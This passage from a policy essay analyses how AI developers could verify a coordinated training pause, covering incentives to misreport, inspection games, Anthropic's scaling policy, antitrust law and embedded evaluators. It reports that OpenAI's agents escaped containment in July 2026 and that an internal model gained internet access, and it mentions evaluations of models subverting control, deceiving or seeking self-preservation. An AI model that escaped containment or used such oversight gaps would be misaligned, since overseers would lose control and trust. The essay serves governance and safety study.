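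A pause agreement changes how developers respond to learning how capable their rivals are. A leader that learns its follower is close has less reason to cut corners if it can also see that the follower has stopped. Hiding capability is then more dangerous than disclosing it, because the parties need to know who has reached the limit. But they will still have that information if the pause collapses. Two developers that learned they were level and then lost faith in the agreement could race more recklessly than if neither had reported anything.

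This is some reason for secrecy before an agreement, but Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. In their model, the race is also risky when nobody knows anything, and information adds risk only when the racing teams themselves learn it. A neutral body that held the figures and kept them from rivals would leave each developer as uncertain about the others as before. The next section discusses this possibility.

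The least dangerous thing a developer can tell rivals is that it has stopped, because this reveals neither its methods nor its exact capability. But it is hard to prove quickly. *Racing to Ruin* suggests that a modest improvement in detection could leave distrustful developers worse off than no improvement, and that they should not rely on an agreement in which each waits for proof that the other has stopped first.

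Technical methods are usually the worst thing to give a rival, since they help it catch up whether or not the pause lasts. However, *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, by offering help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that don't build weapons. The leading AI developers would need to share discoveries that a laggard valued enough to pause in exchange, but that wouldn't help it train a stronger model.

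## Which terms would make honesty less costly for a developer?

A developer at the limit has a reason to lie because the other parties use its answer to decide whether it must stop. Under the earlier condition for honest reporting, those parties can deter lying by catching more lies or punishing them harder. They can also write the pause so that a developer loses less by telling the truth. With a penalty of 2, a developer gains from a lie worth 10 unless rivals would catch it at least 83 per cent of the time. If the lie were worth only 3, a detection rate of 60 per cent would be enough to deter it. If the agreement required the same of every developer regardless of its reported capability, a developer would gain nothing by lying about it.

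### Who has to stop, and on whose word

Under a limit that lets followers catch up, like the one in the 2023 letter, a developer well below the limit loses nothing by telling the truth, but one that has just reached it loses a great deal. The developers whose answers matter most therefore have the most to lose by being honest.

A freeze would stop all frontier training on the same day, whatever level each developer had reached. Nobody would need to know how capable anyone was, but followers would give up more by joining. Suppose a follower is 10 points behind on some agreed scale and gains 2 points a month while the leader stands still. It would draw level after five months under the letter's limit, but would still be 10 points behind at the end of a freeze, so it would sign a freeze only if it feared an accident much more.

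A common compute cap, such as a ban on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, also applies regardless of capability. Developers could continue with smaller runs, and the companies that rent out computers could report some of the operations used. A common date requires even less information, but developers would know it in advance and could rush to finish a large run the day before. Chips would also keep improving during any temporary pause, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so developers might make one large jump when it ends instead of six months of gradual progress.

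As a compromise, the parties could give followers a fixed period to catch up. The leader would stop now and everyone else would stop in three months, whatever their progress, so no developer's stopping date would depend on what it reported. But the parties would need to know the gap to choose the number of months. After three months, the follower in the example would be 4 points behind the leader, while one that was secretly only 2 points behind at the start would be 4 points ahead. Developers would therefore be tempted to under-report during the negotiations instead of during the pause.

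None of these terms removes the temptation to train in secret. A developer in a freeze can still announce that it has stopped training and then continue.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. A developer whose model fails the tests stops training that model and similar ones. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models too. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and training resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

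The third step, in which the others stop, matters most for honesty. A developer that reports a failure and stops alone loses ground to every rival. If they all stop, it loses time but keeps its place. Suppose it loses 10 by stopping alone and 3 by stopping with the others. The next table compares the designs using these invented numbers and a penalty of 2. The detection rates apply only to lies about capability or test results.

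| Kind of pause | Cost of the truth to a developer that should stop | Detection rate needed | What it could still lie about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit that lets followers catch up | 10 | 83% | Its capability |
| Failed test stops one developer | 10 | 83% | Its test results |
| Failed test stops everyone | 3 | 60% | Its test results |
| Freeze | 0 | None | Whether it has stopped |
| Common date or compute cap | 0 | None | When it trained, or with how much compute |

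A scheme that makes bad news easier to report can also give developers a competitive reason to report it. Alaga and Schuett worried that a laggard might trigger a pause to catch up, and that a leader might trigger one dishonestly to hold its rivals back. The outcome depends on what counts as a "similar" model, which they left for later research. A laggard can keep training if only models close to the failed one have to stop, but the leader keeps its lead if every model has to stop.

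False alarms are probably the easier lie to deal with, because a model fails one of these tests by showing that it can do something, and an outsider can ask to see it do so again. A pass is harder to check because the model may not have tried. Alaga and Schuett expected some developers to train their models to pass, and suggested keeping some of the test questions private.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, developers publish their results and stop only because of public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with one another, though a developer could break it and pay the fine. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett wanted the legal version eventually but thought the shared auditor had a realistic chance sooner. They conceded that developers might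 hesitate to give one auditor so much power.

### Pledges that depend on a lead

Anthropic once made a pledge of the kind in the second row of the table. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Anthropic also judged whether its own models had reached the threshold. One argument for abandoning this arrangement, reported in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. So a company can be tempted to under-report even when it has made the promise only to itself.

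Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues on safety grounds that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

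The new policy makes delay depend on Anthropic's lead over its rivals. The main commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends earlier if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

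To get such evidence, Anthropic needs to know what its rivals are about to build, which they have good reason to conceal. If it has four rivals and gives each a 5 per cent chance of soon producing such a model unannounced, the chance that none will is 81 per cent, which hardly counts as clear evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition applies and will have to use its judgement.

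The threshold is also hard to apply. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic had revised the test again and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its own models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating research, and it is unlikely to be more certain about models it has never seen.

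The condition also gives rivals a reason to look weak. A follower that wants Anthropic to wait should hide its progress, so that Anthropic believes its own lead is significant. The follower can then announce its model once it has caught up. Anthropic can anticipate this, so it should discount any sign that a rival is behind. It will therefore probably never have "clear evidence", and the commitment will probably never take effect.

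Anthropic could reverse the burden of proof by committing to delay unless it had clear evidence that a rival was close. The commitment would then apply when Anthropic knew little about its rivals' progress, but developers behind it would gain even more by saying nothing about how close they were.

A second commitment in the policy gives rivals better incentives. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety case, it will match their protections and delay until it has done so. A rival that wants Anthropic to slow down must therefore show how careful it is, and gains nothing by appearing less capable than it is. The condition is still hard to meet, because it covers competitors whose models nobody has heard of.

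How firmly any of this binds Anthropic is open to dispute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by one of the people behind the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made none. A reader of the post objected that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. That seems right about the word "commitment", although publicly breaking even a revocable promise would do the company some harm. Anthropic has also clarified that it may pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover, so outsiders can't conclude from a pause that it thinks it is well ahead.

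Another proposal, which Astral Codex Ten calls the "Surgical Pause", depends even more directly on a lead. Its supporters want the leading laboratory to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models. The pause would then last as long as the laboratory's lead allows, so if the nearest rival were two years behind, it should last a little under two years. The laboratory could do this without anyone else's agreement.

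Suppose the leader thinks its lead is either 3 months or 12. If it stops for 12 months when the lead is 3, a rival overtakes it, and if it stops for 3 when the lead is 12, it gives up nine months of safety work. The follower could tell the leader which is right, but it wants a long pause either way, so it would say "12" in both cases. A cautious leader therefore has to plan for 3. Supporters recommend this caution about both the lead and when danger begins. But it means that a follower that really is a year behind can't make anyone believe it, even though its honesty would have allowed a long pause.

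### Reporting to a neutral body

A developer that reports honestly may lose its right to continue, and may also reveal information its rivals could use. Reporting to a neutral body mainly reduces the second risk. Under Alaga and Schuett's third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests the models and, if one fails, tells the other developers only that a model has failed. Rivals don't need to see the scores or the training methods.

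Suppose a developer loses 10 by stopping and another 4 by being exposed to rivals. If the penalty for hiding is 2, honesty is the better choice only when the detection rate is at least 88 per cent. If a neutral auditor keeps the details secret, the required rate drops only to 83 per cent. But if everyone stops after a failure, so that a developer loses only 3 by stopping, the same secrecy lowers the required rate from 78 per cent to 60. A neutral auditor therefore helps most when the other terms have already made the loss from stopping small.

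The auditor can't keep everything secret, because the notice to stop reveals that some developer failed. If there are only two developers, the one that passed knows the other failed. With four, each developer that passed knows it was one of the other three, and news reports may help it work out which. In an open race, learning that somebody had a dangerous new model might make the others hurry, but here the same notice obliges them to stop. That is a reason never to send the warning without the obligation.

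A shared auditor would also hold several developers' secrets, which would make it a more attractive target for thieves than any one developer. Alaga and Schuett doubted that auditors would be as secure as a leading laboratory. An auditor can also test only the models that developers give it.

### What competition law allows

Competition law is another reason to use a go-between. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Two developers that tell each other when they will reach the limit and agree to stop there are sharing plans and limiting output, which is the kind of conduct these laws exist to prevent. Alaga and Schuett, who stressed that they are not competition lawyers, suggested that developers make separate commitments without discussing them and share test results through an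 auditor. They warned that American courts might not accept the public good as a defence.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his call to slow down. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that he asked for a waiver so that leading laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of having already coordinated a slowdown, possibly harming their paying subscribers. The suit shows that a developer can be sued after little more than public statements in favour of going slower, though the accusation is not evidence of an agreement.

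Officials have been unenthusiastic about a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law allows some cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

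The antitrust risk depends largely on what developers want to tell each other. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures. Woodward has alluded to that statement as a model. But Mondaq cautions that it may not cover coordination on the pace of development, capabilities or release timing. A pause requires developers to share information on these subjects. A developer can probably warn its rivals about a dangerous flaw more safely than it can tell them how strong its next model will be.

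Lawyers disagree about the rest. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thought the laboratories would have done better to stress common safety protocols and treat any delay as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. The article also describes a European case in which carmakers cooperated on cleaning up emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about a billion dollars in fines. That case counts against agreements that limit safety, but a pause would be meant to improve it.

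Critics also doubt the motives behind the request. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called it a pretext for building a cartel, and Hanley and Rao call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable, since a freeze would protect the leading developers' position whatever their motive. Smaller technology companies have raised the same worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

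For now, antitrust law makes honesty riskier, because a frank message to a rival could be used as evidence in court. It also gives a developer that would rather say nothing a respectable excuse. Using an auditor reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since courts can find an agreement among competitors unlawful even when an intermediary arranges it. It would be safer for each developer to sign its own contract and for the Justice Department to review the scheme in advance, using its existing procedure.

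### Acts that cost something

If rivals can't check a developer's promise to stop, a costly action might convince them. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this idea for states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The kinds of cost they distinguish also apply to companies and pauses, though the paper is not about either.

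A *sunk cost* is one the sender bears now, whatever it does later. An *installment cost* is one it will bear later, whatever it does. A sender *ties its hands* if it will bear a cost only if it breaks its word, such as losing its reputation. A *reducible cost* is one it bears now but recovers by keeping its word, like a deposit.

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs work badly as a sign of restraint, because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being trusted. The payoffs in the earlier two-developer games give the same result. A developer whose rival doesn't believe it ends up in an open race and gets 2. If the rival does believe it and pauses, an honest developer pauses too and gets 4, while a cheat trains in secret and gets 5. Being believed is therefore worth 2 to the honest developer and 3 to the cheat, so the cheat would spend any sum that the honest developer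 would spend to prove its sincerity. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

A deposit works better. Each developer would hand over a sum *D* and get it back at the end of the pause unless an inspector had found a breach. An honest developer would lose only the use of the money. A developer that cheats and has a chance *d* of being caught expects 5 − *dD*, so it would prefer to comply when *dD* is more than 1. The deposit must therefore be above 2 if *d* is 50 per cent, and above 10 if *d* is 10 per cent.

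The deposit is a penalty paid in advance, so nobody has to sue to collect it, but it doesn't help reveal a breach. This matters less in the case Patell and Guest had in mind, because a state would certainly notice an attack on its survival. A rival might never notice a developer's secret training, and the developer would then get its deposit back.

They identify two further difficulties that would also affect companies. First, the reward for cheating may outgrow the penalty. A $10 billion deposit is large today, but it is only 1 per cent of the value of a trillion-dollar company, and a decisive lead might be worth far more. Alaga and Schuett's suggestion of tying penalties to revenue would help, although revenue may lag behind the value of a secret model. Second, intentions change, since a chief executive who makes a sincere promise may lose the job before the pause ends.

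The most convincing thing a developer could do is make it impossible for itself to break the pause, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, it might rent its largest group of computers to other customers until the pause was over. Rivals would then only have to confirm that it had no other computers, but audits face the same problem of proving that something doesn't exist. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about states, which would have to show that they had no powerful AI systems unknown to their adversaries.

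An imperfect signal can be enough, however. In the first example of two developers, pausing was the better choice once a developer was two-thirds sure that its rival would pause. A developer that is already 60 per cent sure could reach that threshold with modest evidence.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in 2026, to their own disadvantage. The table shows what outsiders could learn about each case.

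| | What stopped | Who announced it, and when | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning and work on its next model | Its chief executive, in July | No known confirmation |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI, in September; it announced the restart three weeks late | No known confirmation |
| Anthropic, November to January | The main training of its next model | Anthropic, in its prospectus in October and an essay in November | In part, because a false prospectus carries legal risk |

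The first pause came after OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Axios reported that month that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says OpenAI stopped work including reinforcement learning and the next-generation Astra model, and slowed its broader development.

In September an internal model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped again. It used the time to move training offline and, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, had its strongest models attack the new defences. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI made this public on 23 October. The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research,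 had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. Checking fixes is also a different task from checking that training has stopped.

Anthropic's delay is slightly better documented, and by disclosing it in a prospectus the company tied its hands to some extent.

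No other developer is known to have stopped because one of these companies did. OpenAI had resumed training a month before Anthropic's delay began. A rival would also have struggled to infer much from either of OpenAI's pauses, because the company was repairing its own containment, which a developer determined to win the race would also have to do. Even if the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, a past loss of this kind does little to distinguish a cautious developer from an ambitious one with a security problem.

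The late news of the restart would have mattered more under an agreement. A rival that had stopped in September and waited to hear that OpenAI was training again before restarting would have lost an extra 22 days, or about an eighth of a six-month pause. A developer that expects such a delay has a reason not to pause at all. The agreement could prevent this by requiring each developer to give notice before it restarts. The notice would reveal nothing about methods and very little about capability, so an honest developer would lose almost nothing by giving it.

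## How could outsiders check what a developer reports?

A developer's notice that it has stopped training is more believable if an inspector may come and check. In the earlier reporting game, the chance of detection was fixed. In practice, an inspector chooses when to look, and that choice depends on how likely the inspector thinks a breach is. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed arms-control inspections as a game of this kind in 1962.

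In a simple version, a developer gains *v* from an undetected breach and loses *F* if an inspector catches it. The inspector loses *c* by inspecting and gains *b* by catching a breach, where *b* is the harm that a missed breach would have done. Inspections always find a breach if there is one. Each cell of the table gives the developer's payoff first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspector looks | Inspector stays away |
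|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |
| Developer breaches | −*F*, −*c* | *v*, −*b* |

No cell is stable. If the inspector always looked, the developer would comply, and looking would waste money. If the inspector then stopped looking, the developer would breach, and the inspector would want to look again. In the only equilibrium, which is *mixed*, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

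Let *i* be the probability of an inspection. It plays the part that the chance of detection played in the reporting game, so the developer is indifferent between breaching and complying when

*i* = *v* / (*v* + *F*).

Let *x* be the probability of a breach. Looking costs the inspector *c*, and staying away costs it *xb* on average, so the inspector is indifferent when

*x* = *c* / *b*.

With *v* = 10, *F* = 30, *c* = 1 and *b* = 20, the inspector checks 25 per cent of the time and the developer breaches 5 per cent of the time.

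Breaches never fall to zero in this equilibrium, because nobody would pay to inspect a developer that never cheated. A larger penalty doesn't reduce them either. If the penalty *F* rises to 90, the inspector checks only 10 per cent of the time, the developer still breaches 5 per cent of the time, and the share of breaches that go unnoticed rises from 75 per cent to 90. Breaches become less frequent only if inspections become cheaper or the inspector cares more about finding a breach.

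An inspector does much better if it can commit in advance to how often it will inspect. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 26 per cent of the time, whatever it expects to find. If the developer believes this, a breach has an average payoff of −0.4, so the developer always complies. The inspector then loses an average of 0.26 on inspections. Without the commitment, it loses an average of 1 through inspections or missed breaches.

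The schedule is hard to keep to after a long run of clean inspections, because each new one looks like a waste. A contract could fix the inspection rate, or the inspectors could work permanently in the developer's offices. Once their desks and salaries are paid for, another inspection costs very little. If the cost of an inspection, *c*, falls to 0.1, the breach rate falls to 0.5 per cent even without a commitment to the schedule.

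The formula also shows why an inspector's independence matters. An inspector that hopes to sell the developer other services has less to gain from catching a breach. If *b* falls from 20 to 4 for that reason, the breach rate rises from 5 to 25 per cent.

Real inspections also miss breaches. If an inspection has only a 50 per cent chance of finding a breach, the inspector has to inspect half the time, and the breach rate doubles to 10 per cent. If the chance is below 25 per cent, even constant inspection won't deter a developer with these payoffs.

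### What each kind of evidence can show

Rivals in a pause mostly want to know that a developer has no model above the limit and isn't training one. Proving this is much harder than proving that the developer has such a model or is training one. The next table compares five sources of evidence, and its times are rough estimates.

| Source | What it can show | How fast | What it exposes | In use by December 2026 |
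|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips and data centres | That nobody could have hidden a large run, if the count is complete | Months for a first count, then continuous | Sites, capacity and how busy they are | No known scheme covers a developer's whole stock |
| Records of training runs | What a declared run did | Days to weeks | Data and training methods | Partly, for runs the developer selects |
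| On-site evaluators | That a model or run exists, with weaker evidence that none does | Days to notice, months to publish | Much of what the staff know | At Anthropic, and more narrowly at OpenAI |
| Capability tests | That a model is at least this strong | Days to weeks | The model's abilities | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | That a breach happened | Unpredictable | Whatever the person reveals | Legal protection in California and the EU |

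Only the first can come close to proving absence, and it is the one furthest from use.

### Counting chips

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the figure used earlier, can perform about 6 × 10²¹ operations in six months, so some 16,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations during a pause. To rule out a hidden run of that size, an inspector would have to account for 84 per cent of a developer's chips if the developer has 100,000, and more than 98 per cent if it has a million. The inspector would also need to know the true total, including rented chips.

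Outsiders who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to do this. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and an inspector could repeat parts of the run to confirm that it produced the saved snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock. Shavit wanted the scheme to keep developers' data and models confidential.

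An inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of a developer's chips are used for forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the sample size needed hardly depends on how many chips the developer has. If only 0.1 per cent are used for forbidden work, the inspector needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The sample must be drawn from all the developer's chips, because the inspector can't select a chip that is missing from the inventory.

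*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Many of the technologies still need building or serious testing.

Several weak methods can be effective in combination. If each has a 40 per cent chance of exposing a breach, four independent methods together have an 87 per cent chance, which is above the 83 per cent needed to keep developers honest when the penalty was 2. But methods that all rely on the same list of data centres would all miss a breach at a data centre that wasn't on it. Thorough hardware checks also create the security problems that Daley described.

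### Testing models and reading files

Outsiders already test models that the public can't use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Although this wasn't a check on a pause, it gave one organization evidence about four rivals' strongest systems, much as Alaga and Schuett had imagined for their shared auditor.

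METR needs developers to trust it with confidential material. The policy it outlined in February (METR, 2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. METR also reported that, except as noted in the risk report, no company had withheld information from publication that was important to the report's conclusions.

A test can't show whether a developer handed over its strongest model, so even this exercise depended partly on the companies' word. Tests between competitors have been more limited still. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models for behaviour such as self-preservation and flattery. Each company could learn how the other's public models behaved, but not what the other had yet to release.

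An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government a month with advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That gives officials a short look at the next product, but if a developer keeps its best model for its own use, there is no release date to determine when access should begin.

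Evaluators can learn more from a company's files and staff. According to METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, the company supplied existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Even so, METR (2026) found in May that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence because of its sample size and questions.

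Careful reviews take time. Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August, and METR lists its reviews of two sections under 20 October and 5 November, almost ten and twelve weeks later. If rivals had to wait that long to learn whether a developer had stopped, a six-month pause would be nearly half over. During a pause, an evaluator would do better to answer that question immediately and publish its reasons later.

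### From a letter to a desk in the building

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories said in the petition mentioned earlier, "Pacing the Frontier", that they lacked the means to slow down together (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

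The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and called on the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It did not call for any company to slow down at that moment. It warned in particular about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Experts who spoke to Nolan said the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

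Signatories meant something different by slowing down than the 2023 letter's supporters did. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the policy writer Dean Ball, who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than that of 2023. A limit on pace is probably harder to verify than a stop, because an inspector who finds a training run must also work out whether it exceeds the limit.

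Mowshowitz also quotes a more specific plan from Samuel Hammond. Companies would form a consortium, with a narrow exemption from competition law, and fund an independent body to test models, monitor how developers use them internally, collect incident reports and enforce coordinated delays. The body would need an authority over member companies that METR doesn't have. Because those companies would fund it, they could also weaken it by cutting its budget unless they had committed the money in advance.

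Six weeks after the statement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", a step one company could take alone. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this the key step in making any commitment about pace verifiable, and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

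Amodei wrote that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In terms of the inspection game, placing them permanently inside the company makes each inspection take little effort and commits the inspectors to keep looking. Altman agreed that same day that employee-like access was a good idea and promised that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

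### What Anthropic allowed

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first named evaluator, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic was to pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. This is the problem of a low *b*. Accenture might well report a breach anyway, but rivals would have reason to wonder whether it would.

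METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. By the end of November, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

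Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. NDTV describes a middle tier whose members will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

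Excluding model architecture would matter little for checking a pause, since an evaluator can measure how many chips a training run used, and for how long, without knowing how the model works. A more serious limit is that METR sees roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see. If Anthropic's leaders hid a run from those teams, they could probably hide it from METR as well. But hiding a run from colleagues whose job is to ask about such things would be harder than hiding it only from outsiders.

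### What OpenAI allowed

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for on-site security, disputes, publication and conflicts of interest.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and, under a preliminary agreement, test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit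 of OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo are narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but not because it is unflattering. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, said that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal chat.

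These rules suit a study of how a given model behaves, which is what OpenAI agreed to, but they would work badly for checking a pause. A developer hiding a model would leave it off the list of models to examine, and the rule about unapproved staff would discourage anyone who wanted to mention it.

Apollo's right to disclose OpenAI's refusals might help. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Silence in the earlier disclosure examples was hard to interpret because a developer might have had nothing to show, but a recorded refusal to confirm a particular point is much harder to excuse.

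Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the partners credible, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's September promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was harsher. Its article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. It also noted that OpenAI described METR's assignment as less expansive than METR had proposed. In a statement to NPR, OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

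Even generous access is of limited use without enough people to read the material. Three researchers from METR and another non-profit investigated OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. A developer that hid a forbidden run among thousands of permitted ones could be fairly safe from detection by a team of that size.

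### What the law makes developers report

Legislators didn't write the three laws with compute thresholds to police a pause, but each requires developers to report something about their models.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a report before a model exists. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or of learning that its model will meet it. According to a recital, providers can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, because they have to plan large runs and set aside the computing power in advance. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

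Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and obtain access to source code if necessary. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers would be very useful in a pause, but the Act covers models that companies put on the European market and excludes research and development before that point. A recital also exempts some models that a company uses only for its own internal processes, though it says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer could still argue that the Act doesn't yet cover a hidden model that it has used only for research and never put on the market.

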